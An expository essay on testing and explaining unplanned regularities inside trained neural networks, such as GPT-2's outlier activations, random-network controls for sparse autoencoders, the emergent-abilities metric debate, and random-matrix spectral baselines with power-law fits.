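# Unexplained regularities in trained neural networks: how to test, explain and report them

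## What counts as an unexplained regularity

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, which an automatic procedure called training sets. People who measure what is inside a trained network often find regularities that nobody planned. Some of these now have a good explanation, but many have only a partial one or none.

*Basic Facts about Language Model Internals* (2023), by the AI safety company Conjecture, reports an example in GPT-2, the family of language models that OpenAI released in 2019. Conjecture plotted histograms of the numbers GPT-2 computes internally as it processes text. Nearly all of them fell close to a bell curve, which was not very surprising, since each number is a sum of very many small contributions and such sums tend towards a bell curve. But a few values lay far outside it, always in the same places. In the smallest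 GPT-2, one position was strongly positive and another strongly negative across many tokens and layers. Setting the outliers to zero made the model's predictions much worse, but Conjecture wrote that it was "unclear what is causing these outliers nor what their purpose, if any, is".

Conjecture deliberately published the puzzle without an answer. It argued that anyone facing a large problem of unknown difficulty should first look at a lot of data to get a rough picture of the problem. Researchers studying how networks work had mostly analysed small parts of them, and few had tabulated the distributions of a model's internal numbers, although anyone with a copy of the model could. Conjecture thought such statistics, though not explanations themselves, would limit which theories of the network could be true, give theorists something definite to explain, and occasionally turn up a surprise worth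 investigating. It also had a safety motive, because knowing how a network's internal representations form might one day help people catch deceptive behaviour during training, though nothing in the catalogue comes close to making that possible.

### The parts of a network

A network passes its input through a series of layers. In the most basic networks, each layer multiplies the vector it receives by a matrix and then applies a simple non-linear function. The matrix entries are the network's weights, which stay fixed after training. Activations are the numbers that pass through the network for a given input, so they vary from input to input.

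Training begins from random weights, called the initialisation. The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the outputs are. For a language model, it is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that came next. An optimiser adjusts the weights over many thousands of steps. At each step, it computes the gradient, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction. The learning rate sets the size of the step. Adam, a common optimiser for language models, adapts the step size separately for each weight. Many training recipes also use weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. A seed fixes the random choices, mainly the initial weights and the order of the data, so a run with a new seed is an independent repeat of the same recipe.

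GPT-2 is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. It cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each one, 768 numbers long in the smallest GPT-2. This vector is the residual stream. No layer replaces it. Each layer reads it and adds something to it:

x becomes x + attention(norm(x)), and then x becomes x + feedforward(norm(x)).

Attention brings in information from other tokens, while the feed-forward block works on each token separately. Both add their output to one running sum, so whatever an early layer adds remains available to later layers. *Talking Heads*, an analysis of two language models, found layers that write into a small set of directions that later layers read.

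"Norm" stands for normalisation. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which subtracts the average of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and offset to each coordinate. Many later models use RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. With either method, one huge coordinate shrinks all the others. For example, if a vector has 768 entries of size about 1 and one of them changes to 100, the root mean square rises from about 1 to about 3.7, and the other 767 reach the next layer at roughly a quarter of their former size.

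### Eigenvalues and singular values

A weight matrix in GPT-2 can have millions of entries, and looking at them one at a time reveals little. The matrix's spectrum, the full set of its eigenvalues or singular values, summarizes what the matrix does as a whole.

The matrix M with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5) turns the vector (0, 1) into (0, 5), and (1, −2) into (3, −6). Both vectors keep their direction and get longer by factors of 5 and 3, which are the eigenvalues of M. Vectors in other directions rotate as well as stretch. Singular values measure only the stretching. M turns a circle of radius 1 into an ellipse, and the singular values are the half-lengths of the ellipse's two axes: √45, about 6.7, for inputs along (1, 1), and √5, about 2.2, for inputs along (1, −1). They are also the square roots of the eigenvalues of MᵀM, which here has rows (25, 20) and (20, 25).

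Weight matrices are often rectangular, and only square matrices have eigenvalues, so researchers mostly use singular values, which every matrix has. If all the singular values are about equal, the matrix stretches its input by about the same amount in every direction. If a few are much larger than the rest, the output depends mainly on a few directions of the input. If some are close to zero, the input along the corresponding directions has almost no effect on the output.

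### Regularities, artefacts and oddities

A regularity is a pattern that recurs across inputs, layers, training runs or models and that nobody designed in. The second condition is easier to meet than the first, because developers design the training process but almost never know the mechanisms it produces, as *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out. When networks with different seeds, data and architectures all show the same pattern, the cause is presumably something they share. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) takes such agreement as a sign that a simple explanation may exist.

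A regularity does not have to be surprising to count as unexplained, because surprise depends on the observer and wears off whether or not anyone has found the cause. By contrast, *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2025) defines "deep learning phenomena" as surprising observations that seem to conflict with what people expect of networks.

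Some patterns recur reliably but are artefacts, produced by the processing rather than by anything the network learned. Conjecture's catalogue probably contains one. Its histogram of GPT-2's gradients has spikes at 0.0001 and −0.0001, which Conjecture attributed to gradient clipping, a routine that cuts gradients off at a set limit.

A pattern can also be real but badly described. Conjecture at first called GPT-2's weights nearly Gaussian (bell-shaped) and offered several hypotheses about why, one being that the weights had hardly moved from their Gaussian initialisation. Readers who commented on *Basic Facts about Language Model Internals* objected that some of the curves did not look Gaussian, and one reported that exponential decays fitted them better. Seven weeks later, in *Basic facts about language models during training* (2023), Conjecture agreed. The weights had heavier tails than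 a bell curve (extreme values were more common), so they must have moved a long way during training. Conjecture had proposed its hypothesis to explain a Gaussian shape that the weights did not have.

Some oddities belong to a single training run. For the follow-up, Conjecture used Pythia, a family of open models whose developers saved copies throughout training. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the matrix that turns the final vector into word predictions began to grow abnormally after 20,000 steps. Conjecture could not tell whether this was in some sense natural or a quirk of that run, and nobody could have with only one run per model size. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) assembled runs from ten random seeds at each of five smaller sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Training went much the same way across seeds. They flagged any run whose final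 accuracy on a task was more than two standard deviations from the average for its size, which picked out only two of the fifty runs. Both had 410 million parameters, and they were the only runs with sudden spikes in the loss. A researcher who had trained only one of those two could easily have mistaken its quirks for properties of the whole family. Agreement across ten seeds is much better evidence, but the runs still share one dataset and one architecture, and the largest of these models is well short of 1.3 billion parameters.

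### Degrees of explanation

A regularity in a neural network can be unexplained even though every step of the network's computation can be calculated. As Jeffares and van der Schaar observe, anyone with the weights and an input can calculate every activation exactly, and then the loss, the gradients and the next update to every weight. In one sense, this long list of multiplications and additions completely explains why a certain coordinate of GPT-2's residual stream is enormous at the fortieth token. But a list of the same form would exist if the coordinate were small, and the list doesn't explain why the coordinate is also enormous at the forty-first token, or why so many other language models have coordinates like it.

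Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, described the same gap. Fewer than a hundred lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and students understand those lines. The trained network can be inspected just as easily, yet nobody Lillicrap and Kording knew felt that they grasped how it worked. They thought understanding requires a compact description, and they doubted that a capable network has one, because most of what it contains is miscellaneous knowledge about the world (their example is balloons) that does not compress. This is a serious worry about understanding a whole network, but it applies less to regularities, which are by nature compressible. For example, "the singular values fall off as a power law" fits on one line. Simon and colleagues are more hopeful for a related reason. They see complexity as the obstacle,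 since every quantity can be measured, and they expect lawful behaviour mostly in coarse averages over many weights and inputs.

Besides being short, an explanation has to predict something beyond the case it was made for. Jeffares and van der Schaar show this with a joke theory. They round a network's parameters and count the prime numbers among them, and in published examples of two well-known phenomena the count follows test performance closely. The theory is brief and fits the data, but nobody should expect it to hold for the next network. Jeffares and van der Schaar also want an explanation to be useful in practice, and Sharkey and colleagues define understanding partly by practical success. It seems better to treat usefulness as a separate matter. It is a good reason to work on one explanation rather than another, but an account that correctly predicts new cases explains them even if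 no engineer ever needs it.

Simon and colleagues review several patterns, some better explained than others. Neural collapse is nearly explained. Late in training, a classifier's final-layer activations for each class bunch tightly around their average, and the averages sit at equal distances from one another. Theorists later showed that this arrangement is the one that minimises the usual loss together with a little weight decay. Another pattern was first noticed in linear networks, where a certain difference between the matrices of neighbouring layers stays constant during idealised training. This follows from symmetries in how the weights enter the network. The same reasoning then led researchers to conserved quantities in non-linear networks, which is strong evidence for the explanation.

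The edge of stability is perhaps half explained. When researchers train a network by plain gradient descent on the full dataset, with learning rate η, the curvature of the loss in its most curved direction rises and then hovers near 2/η. This value can be derived from a simple loss of ½λw², where λ is the curvature. One step takes w to (1 − ηλ)w, so once λ exceeds 2/η, the steps overshoot by more each time. Theorists have also worked out how the resulting oscillations push the curvature back down, but their proofs of why it rises cover only deep linear networks. Scaling laws are less well explained. A model's loss falls as a power of its size, its data and its computing budget, regularly enough for companies to use in planning, but theorists cannot yet reliably calculate the exponents in advance for realistic settings.

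Extreme activations have also become better understood since Conjecture's post. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) studies massive activations, which appear at only a few tokens and are closely related to the GPT-2 outliers. It traces their recurring properties to particular components of the model. Researchers were still studying how massive activations develop during training in October 2026, when *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* tracked their growth.

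### Five questions and four cases

"Unexplained" therefore needs a complement: unexplained in what respect? Five questions cover most of what a researcher could want to know.

1. Is the pattern real? The measurement may have produced it, or an untrained network may show it as well.
2. How far does it extend? *What generic regularities exist in trained vs. untrained networks?*, a working notebook from 2026, records as a "general claim" that the distribution of weights broadens in training. The evidence is five runs of one network with 169 parameters, and the notebook goes on to list the other widths, depths and tasks still to try.
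3. What does it do? Something in the network may depend on the pattern, or nothing may.
4. What produces it? The answer names components of the network and ingredients of the training recipe. For the outliers, Conjecture suspected an interaction between Adam and LayerNorm.
5. Why does training favour it? Many settings of the weights can reach a similar loss, and training arrives at ones with this pattern. For neural collapse there is an answer. For other patterns the answer may be that training does not favour them at all and merely leaves a by-product alone.

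Most work in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks, studies what the parts of a network do. Sharkey and colleagues describe the field's procedure as splitting the network into parts, proposing a role for each part, and testing the proposal. Simon and colleagues note that the field has given less attention to how and why the mechanisms form.

The answer to one question can also be evidence about another. Conjecture wondered whether the outlier dimensions were spare room where layers dump garbage values. A reader replied that deleting garbage should do little harm, whereas deleting the outliers did a lot. The objection is good but not conclusive, because removing a huge coordinate also changes how normalisation rescales all the others, which could cause some of the damage.

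Most of the evidence on how to answer these questions comes from four cases. In the smaller GPT-2 models, the matrices that write to the residual stream grow from one block to the next, while most of those that read from it stay about the same size. The singular values of GPT-2's weight matrices follow a heavy-tailed curve quite unlike that of a random Gaussian matrix. Many transformers have outlier dimensions and massive activations, often together with attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a lot of attention regardless of their meaning. In grokking, a network that has long since memorised its training data suddenly begins to do well on new examples. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that grokking was discovered because a researcher went on holiday and forgot to stop a training run.

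## Ruling out an artefact of the measurement

Before asking what a pattern does or where it comes from, a researcher has to know whether training produced it. A plot of a network's internals depends on the network, the text run through it, the method of analysis, the score being plotted and the software that loaded the weights. Any of these can produce a pattern. The researcher can find out which one did by changing them one at a time and remaking the plot.

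### Other inputs and other seeds

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that predicted the emotions in the photographs, because it tested many spots without correcting for their number. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), Méloux and colleagues ran a similar test on a language model. They gave BERT, an early model from Google, random weights in place of its trained ones and fed it 300 sentences from film reviews. In each layer, they looked for correlations between the sentiment of the review and the main directions in which the activations varied. Some correlations passed the usual threshold of p < 0.05, meaning that chance alone would produce one as strong less than one time in twenty. These correlations could not reflect anything the network had learned,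 since its weights were random. If researchers test 600 correlations on pure noise, they should expect about 30 to pass.

Repeating the measurement on new sentences would expose most of these artefacts, because noise in a new sample produces high values in different places. If a pattern moves or vanishes when the inputs change, the finding does not hold.

The regularity also has to recur across seeds, but the claim needs careful wording. Two training runs may well put an enormous coordinate at different positions in the residual stream, since nothing in the training recipe distinguishes position 100 from position 500. Some coordinate has to be enormous in each run, but a claim about position 100 can fail on the second seed even though the phenomenon is real.

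### The same analysis on an untrained network

Testing on new inputs does not catch every artefact. Méloux and colleagues also trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from the activations, on the same random BERT. It still did better than chance on sentences it had not seen. Random layers scramble their input, but two reviews that share words still have similar activations, so a classifier can learn that certain words go with praise. This result would hold for any number of new reviews, but it shows nothing about what training does. Catching this kind of artefact requires running the whole analysis on a network with the same architecture and random weights. If the pattern is equally strong there, training did not produce it.

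Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this control to sparse autoencoders (SAEs), a popular tool for interpreting activations. An SAE is a small, separately trained network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each dictionary entry, or latent, stands for one readable feature, such as legal language. To check, they have a language model explain a latent from passages that activate it. A language model then uses the explanation to judge in which passages the marked words are the ones that activate the latent. The latent counts as interpretable if these judgements are accurate.

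Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, each in five versions:

- the ordinary trained model;
- the model as it stood before its first training step;
- the model with all its weights replaced by Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance;
- the same, but with the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input) left in place;
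- the trained model with a fresh random vector for every occurrence of every token, so that it could not tell one word from another. This version ought to fail.

The scores cover 100 latents per SAE. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the version with scrambled tokens stayed near chance. In the smallest models, the trained version had a clearer lead.

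Heap and colleagues suggest that readable features in a random network could come from language itself, because any passage involves only a few of many possible concepts. If an input is a sparse mixture, x = Dz with z mostly zeros, then multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. This is the same sparse mixture along new directions, which an SAE can find much as it could find the original ones. In toy experiments, random networks also made their inputs look sparser. Heap and colleagues left open whether this effect or the sparsity already in language matters more in transformers.

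The latents did differ in one respect. In the random models they mostly responded to one token or a handful at every depth, while in the trained models they responded to a wider spread of tokens in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract features. So a high score does not establish that an SAE has found learned features, but as Heap and colleagues acknowledge, the control does not show that SAEs find nothing learned.

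Often a pattern appears in both networks but more strongly in the trained one, and then the researcher needs a number. Méloux and colleagues propose an ordinary significance test in which random networks serve as the null hypothesis. Run the analysis on B random networks, count how many score at least as high as the trained one, and compute

p = (1 + count) / (B + 1).

With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p is 1/21, about 0.048. With 100, p is below 0.05 only if at most four of them match the trained network.

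The test compared trained models with 100 random networks on three probing tasks. For sentiment, every layer of trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but none was significantly better than the random networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were significantly better. The third task was to predict a place's latitude and longitude from Pythia's activations for its name. For this task, the random networks kept the trained embeddings, which alone explained about 45 per cent of the variance in location. This fell to about 38 per cent by the last random layer. The trained layers did somewhat better than the random ones, and by the last layers the difference was far too large to be due to chance. The geographical finding therefore holds, but the effect is smaller, because most of the location information was already in the embeddings. The lack of a significant difference for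 sentiment is less decisive than it looks, because the trained model's advantage grew in later layers and the test used only 1,000 sentences.

A random network that keeps the trained embeddings tests what the layers add, while a fully random one tests whether training had any effect. Heap and colleagues found that models with random weights of the same variance as the trained model's resembled the trained model more closely than the initial model did, so researchers who compare only with the initial model may mistake a change in the scale of the weights for learned structure. For a pattern in the weights themselves, the matching control is a random matrix, which needs its own theory.

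A test can also randomise the tool and leave the network alone. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on Google's Gemma-2-2B while holding parts of each SAE at or near random values. These constrained SAEs scored 0.87 on interpretability against 0.90 for normal ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 when used to edit the model's behaviour. This is slightly weaker evidence against SAEs than it appears, because the most lenient constraint let each direction move as long as its cosine similarity to its random start stayed at 0.8 or above, which still allows a similarity of 0.6 to some useful direction. Two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so an SAE could still learn a lot under this constraint.

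Korznikov and colleagues' experiment with artificial data is harder to dismiss. They built vectors from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. Three of four SAE designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, nearly all of them common.

### Shuffled data and labels

Shuffling breaks the link between the data and whatever the pattern supposedly reflects. In a version that takes little compute, the researcher assigns the labels "positive" and "negative" to the reviews at random and fits the probe again without changing the network. If the probe does as well as before, it was memorising, or the test sentences had leaked into the fit.

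A more demanding version retrains the network itself on shuffled labels. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) applied it to saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered to an image classifier. A classifier trained on shuffled labels can memorise its images but cannot learn what a bird looks like, so a map that depends on such learning should change. Some methods produced maps that depended neither on the model nor on the relation between images and labels. Adebayo and colleagues compared these methods to edge detection, which needs no trained model.

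Heap and colleagues ran a similar test on the input by scrambling the tokens. Readable latents still appeared without the trained weights but disappeared when words no longer had consistent vectors, which suggests that the latents come from the text.

If a regularity persists when a network is trained on shuffled labels, that undermines only claims about content. A heavy-tailed spectrum that persisted, for example, would still be a regularity of training, but the researcher could no longer attribute it to anything meaningful in the data.

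### A different metric

Suppose a task has answers ten tokens long and the grader accepts only perfect ones. A small model gets each token right with probability 0.8 and a larger model with probability 0.95. If errors are independent, the small model gives a perfect answer 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11 of the time and the larger one 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60. An improvement of less than a fifth in per-token accuracy therefore multiplies the score by more than five.

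This arithmetic underlies a long dispute. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the leaps came mainly from the scoring. If the loss falls smoothly with model size, the probability p of getting a token right rises smoothly. But the exact-match score on L tokens scales as p^L, which stays near zero over a wide range of model sizes and then rises sharply. The expected number of wrong tokens, L(1 − p), falls smoothly over the same range.

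Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 models of several sizes, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, roughly the number of wrong tokens, performance improved steadily with model size rather than suddenly. With more test questions, even the small models scored above chance on exact match. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scores, both all-or-nothing. That figure would be more informative if we also knew what proportion of all tasks were scored in those two ways. Schaeffer and colleagues also deliberately produced apparent emergence in image networks, for instance by counting a reconstructed photograph as a success only if its error fell below a cut-off.

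One well-known example fits their account. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) cites models of 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters that got 1, 8 and 80 per cent of three-digit additions right. If each answer were three independent digits, the accuracy per digit would be the cube root of these figures, or about 22, 43 and 93 per cent. Plotted against the logarithm of model size, accuracy per digit climbs no more steeply from 13 to 175 billion parameters than from 6 to 13 billion, so the sudden jump disappears. This estimate is rough, because errors in neighbouring digits tend to occur together and models do not always split numbers into digits.

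Berti and colleagues are unconvinced by the rescoring. A model that answers 2724 to 4237 + 5487 is one token away from the correct answer, 9724, but wrong by 7,000. They also point out that Schaeffer and colleagues plotted some results on a logarithmic axis, where a rise from under 10 per cent to nearly 100 per cent looks gradual. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) reports a related problem on a word-unscrambling task, where token edit distance barely separated easy questions from hard ones and correlated poorly with exact match. If a score doesn't track the ability, a smooth curve is weak evidence that the ability improved smoothly.

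Some bends remain under better continuous scores. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested saved copies of models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions. All three sizes performed at the level of guessing until their training loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. The bend remained when Du and colleagues replaced accuracy with the probability the model gave to the correct option. This is a modest kind of emergence, though, because performance improved gradually after the threshold.

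Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, identified a cause of sudden jumps that neither side had considered, random variation between training runs. They trained small transformers from hundreds of seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. At many model sizes, the runs fell into two clusters, one of successes and one of failures, and the proportion of successes rose gradually with model size. A curve drawn through one run per size jumps when neighbouring points come from different clusters, so the same recipe looked "emergent" with one seed and smooth with another. The clusters remained when they scored the models continuously, by the highest loss on any token of the answer. They saw similar clusters on MMLU when they partly reset a 500-million-parameter language model 80 times and retrained it. If large models behave the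 same way, a jump can be real even though the model size at which it appears depends partly on chance. Nobody has tested this by training hundreds of large models from scratch.

Berti and colleagues also describe a study by Sun and Wang of several thousand public models, in which none of twelve benchmarks showed a sharp transition. But pooling models trained with different recipes would blur even real jumps if they occurred at different model sizes. On balance, all-or-nothing scoring explains a good part of the original evidence for emergence, but not all of it.

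A newly reported jump is in doubt if it disappears under several continuous scores that each track the ability in question. Even then, only the sharpness of the improvement is an artefact. A user who needs perfect ten-token answers still gets them 60 per cent of the time from the larger model, compared with 11 per cent from the smaller one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends further checks, such as varying the prompts, separating easy questions from hard ones, and looking for an internal quantity that changes before the visible jump. The choice of metric also matters in grokking.

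### What the software did to the weights

Many researchers inspect language models with the TransformerLens library. Its standard loading command changes the weights by default, as documented in *transformer_lens.HookedTransformer*. The library multiplies LayerNorm's learned scale into the matrix applied to LayerNorm's output. It also subtracts the mean from the weights that write to the residual stream, which is harmless because LayerNorm would subtract it anyway. These changes alter plots of the weights without affecting the model's predicted probabilities.

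If the raw reading matrices have the same size in every block but the LayerNorm scales double from the first block to the last, the processed matrices will double in size too. Anyone who claims that the matrices that read from GPT-2's residual stream stay the same size while those that write to it grow therefore has to say whether they mean the raw or the processed matrices. Other defaults can create new patterns. The library moves a set of attention biases into a single output bias, leaving exact zeros in their place. It also adds an extra token to the start of each text, which matters a great deal in studies of what happens at the first token.

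TransformerLens version 3 introduced a new way of loading models that keeps the raw weights unless the user asks for processing, according to its migration guide. Two people can therefore plot "the weights of GPT-2", one with old code and one with new, and get different pictures without either making a mistake.

The check is to load the model without processing and plot again, which takes one line of code. If the pattern disappears, a claim about the raw weights is wrong. A claim about the processed weights may still hold, since a matrix with the scale folded in describes what a layer does to its normalised input. The raw matrix is better for questions about training because it is what the optimiser adjusted. Another documentation page, *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode*, recommends the processed version for measuring the size of the residual stream.

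### Patterns too intricate to be noise

Some discoveries seem to need none of these checks. Robert Hooke didn't need a significance test when he saw cells through a microscope in the seventeenth century. In *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, Olah and Jermyn (2024) argue that research on the insides of networks is at a similarly early stage and can rely on what they call the signal of structure. By this they mean structure in an observation that "cannot be an artifact of measurement" or have come from another source, and so must reflect something in the object, even if nobody understands it yet. Their examples include the weights between curve-detecting neurons in an image network, which form a pattern far too orderly for chance. They add that such evidence holds up even when cherry-picked, just as Hooke's cells would still be real if he had first looked at hundreds of uninteresting things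 and not reported them.

The argument needs two premises, that the pattern is too intricate to be noise and that nothing other than the network could have produced it. Olah and Jermyn show why the second is necessary with the example of saliency maps, some of which look strikingly detailed even though most of the detail comes from the input photograph. Such a map is clearly not noise, but it may still reveal nothing about the network.

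Structure that comes from the input is harder to recognise in the random transformers studied by Heap and colleagues than in a saliency map, where the outline of the original bird is visible. A latent that responds to a single word across thousands of passages looks like something a network has learned, and a gallery of such latents from a random network would persuade most readers that the network had learned them. A pattern this intricate can't be due to chance, but only a control can show that it doesn't come from the text.

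The signal of structure is therefore most trustworthy when there are few other sources to exclude. A plot of weights contains no input, so the only possible sources left are the initialisation, the architecture, the optimiser and the software. GPT-2's outlier coordinates are an intermediate case because they are activations, which depend on text. Still, it is hard to see how English prose could single out the same coordinate of the residual stream on page after page.

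Olah and Jermyn also warn against summary statistics. They illustrate this with Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets that have the same means, standard deviations and correlation but look completely different when plotted. A change to their own method for extracting features looked promising on the summary numbers until they read the features. The SAE scores show the same problem, since averages over many latents hid the difference between a trained network and a random one. Another statistic, the spread of tokens to which a latent responds, revealed the difference, but Heap and colleagues chose it because they and others had noticed how many latents respond to only one or a few tokens.

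So the advice to look closely and the demand for null hypotheses conflict less than they seem to, and Méloux and colleagues exempt exploratory work from their framework. But cherry-picking is defensible only for showing that something exists, and most claims about networks are also about how common it is. Ten beautiful latents picked from a dictionary of 73,728 don't show what the other 73,718 are like.

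## Comparing weights with a random baseline: eigenvalue spectra

Researchers usually have to run a random network to find out what a measurement gives on it. For weight matrices, they can also use a formula that the mathematicians Vladimir Marchenko and Leonid Pastur derived in 1967 for the spectrum of a large random matrix. It gives the spectrum a weight matrix would have if its entries were independent, which researchers can then compare with the spectrum of a trained matrix.

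### The Marchenko–Pastur law

Let W be a matrix with N rows and M columns, where N is at least M, and let its entries be independent random numbers with mean zero and variance σ². The law describes the eigenvalues of WᵀW/N, which are the squares of W's singular values divided by N. In a large matrix they fill the range from

σ²(1 − √(M/N))² to σ²(1 + √(M/N))²,

and essentially none fall outside it. For a 4096 by 1024 matrix with unit variance, √(M/N) is 1/2, so the range runs from 0.25 to 2.25. If λ₋ and λ₊ are the two limits, the density of eigenvalues at a point λ between them is

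√((λ₊ − λ)(λ − λ₋)) / (2πσ²λM/N).

The eigenvalues of WᵀW/4096 spread out because its off-diagonal entries, though small, have a large combined effect. Each diagonal entry is an average of 4096 squares, so it is very close to 1. Each off-diagonal entry is an average of 4096 products of unrelated numbers, so its typical size is only 1/64. But there are about a million of these entries, and a symmetric 1024 by 1024 matrix of such noise has eigenvalues from about −1 to 1, since 2 × √1024/64 = 1. Adding the diagonal shifts this to a range of about 0 to 2, and the exact calculation gives 0.25 to 2.25.

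In a random matrix of this size, the largest eigenvalue nearly always lies within a few hundredths of 2.25, so chance would almost never produce an eigenvalue of 3. The entries don't have to be Gaussian. Setting each entry to +1 or −1 by coin flip gives the same range, and so does any other distribution with the same variance whose extreme values are rare enough (technically, its fourth moment must be finite).

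An eigenvalue above the limit therefore means that one of the assumptions fails, but not necessarily that the entries are correlated. A single column with entries ten times the usual size produces an eigenvalue of about 100 even when all the entries are independent. TransformerLens's default processing can also widen the spectrum, because it folds the LayerNorm scales into the weights, which stretches some input directions more than others.

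### Shuffling the entries

A simple control for some of these alternatives is to shuffle the trained matrix's entries randomly and recompute the spectrum. The shuffled matrix contains the same numbers, including any extreme ones, so any feature of the spectrum that disappears must have depended on their arrangement.

Suppose each entry of a 4096 by 1024 matrix W is the product of a sign (+1 or −1) for its row and a sign for its column. A histogram of the entries shows two equal bars, as it would for coin flips. But every row is a copy of one vector or its negative, so WᵀW/4096 has a single non-zero eigenvalue, 1024. If we shuffle the entries, the eigenvalues lie between 0.25 and 2.25.

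Shuffling preserves the average of the entries, and even a small average can produce a large eigenvalue. If the entries have unit variance and the matrix has 1024 columns, an average of 0.1 produces an eigenvalue above 10 in both the original and the shuffled matrix. Shuffling removes any difference in size between columns, so if the spectrum narrows after shuffling, a few large columns may have made the original spectrum wide. Shuffling within each column would check for this.

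The shuffled matrix also supplies the scale for the formula. *Diffract* (2026), a study of how language models' weights change when developers adapt them to a new domain, estimates the scale for its Marchenko–Pastur fits from a randomised copy of each matrix. An outlier can make this estimate too high. If 1023 eigenvalues follow the random law with an average of 1, and one more eigenvalue is 200, the overall average is about 1.2. The calculated upper limit then rises from 2.25 to about 2.7, which could hide a genuine departure at 2.5.

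### Random-looking entries, heavy-tailed spectra

Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney compared trained networks with this baseline in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). One of their examples was the first fully connected layer of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. A random matrix of the same size, 4096 by 9216, would have eigenvalues between 0.11 and 2.78 times the variance of its entries. The trained layer's spectrum instead had a long tail that followed a power law. Martin and Mahoney found similar tails in nearly every network they examined.

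Martin and Mahoney described five stages by which spectra go from random to heavy-tailed, and *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney, 2025) sets out to model them. In the first stage, the whole spectrum fits the random law. In the second, a few eigenvalues move past that law's upper limit, and in the third they form separate spikes. In the fourth, the edge of the bulk begins to stretch, and in the fifth the heavy tail dominates the spectrum. A sixth stage, in which the matrix loses most of its rank, is a form of breakdown.

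Hodgkinson and colleagues stress that the eigenvalues of trained weight matrices are heavy-tailed but the individual weights are not. Conjecture did find slightly heavy tails in GPT-2's individual weights, but these would not explain the heavy-tailed spectrum, because even matrices with independent, exponentially distributed entries obey the Marchenko–Pastur law. The tail in the spectrum must therefore come from how training arranged the weights, or from differences in size between rows or columns.

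### Fitting a power law

Martin and Mahoney summarise each tail by one number. They assume that above some cutoff the density of eigenvalues falls as λ^(−α), and they estimate the exponent α, usually written alpha. A smaller alpha means a heavier tail. The standard estimate from n eigenvalues at or above the cutoff is

α = 1 + n / Σ ln(λᵢ/cutoff).

For the eigenvalues 1, 1.5, 2, 4 and 8, with a cutoff of 1, the natural logarithms are 0, 0.41, 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08. They add up to 4.56, so alpha is 1 + 5/4.56, or about 2.1.

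For the same matrix, raising the cutoff to 2 leaves three eigenvalues and changes alpha to 2.4. Raising it to 4 leaves two and changes alpha to 3.9. Even with the cutoff at 1, the estimate is very uncertain, because its standard error is roughly (α − 1)/√n, or 0.5 here. With 500 eigenvalues in the tail, the standard error would be about 0.05, although the formula assumes independent values, which eigenvalues are not.

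The cutoff therefore needs a rule. Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2020), in *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks*, used WeightWatcher, a tool that tries many cutoffs and keeps the one with the smallest Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance (the largest gap between the cumulative curves of the data and the fit). They say this works very well for exponents between 2 and 4 but becomes imprecise outside that range. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models*, always use the top half of the eigenvalues because they found the results more stable. These two rules can give different alphas for the same layer.

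Neither rule guarantees that there is a power law to measure. The formula gives an exponent for any list of positive numbers. It gives about 3.5 for the top half of the spectrum of the random 4096 by 1024 matrix, which has no heavy tail. Someone who saw only that number might well mistake the matrix for a trained one.

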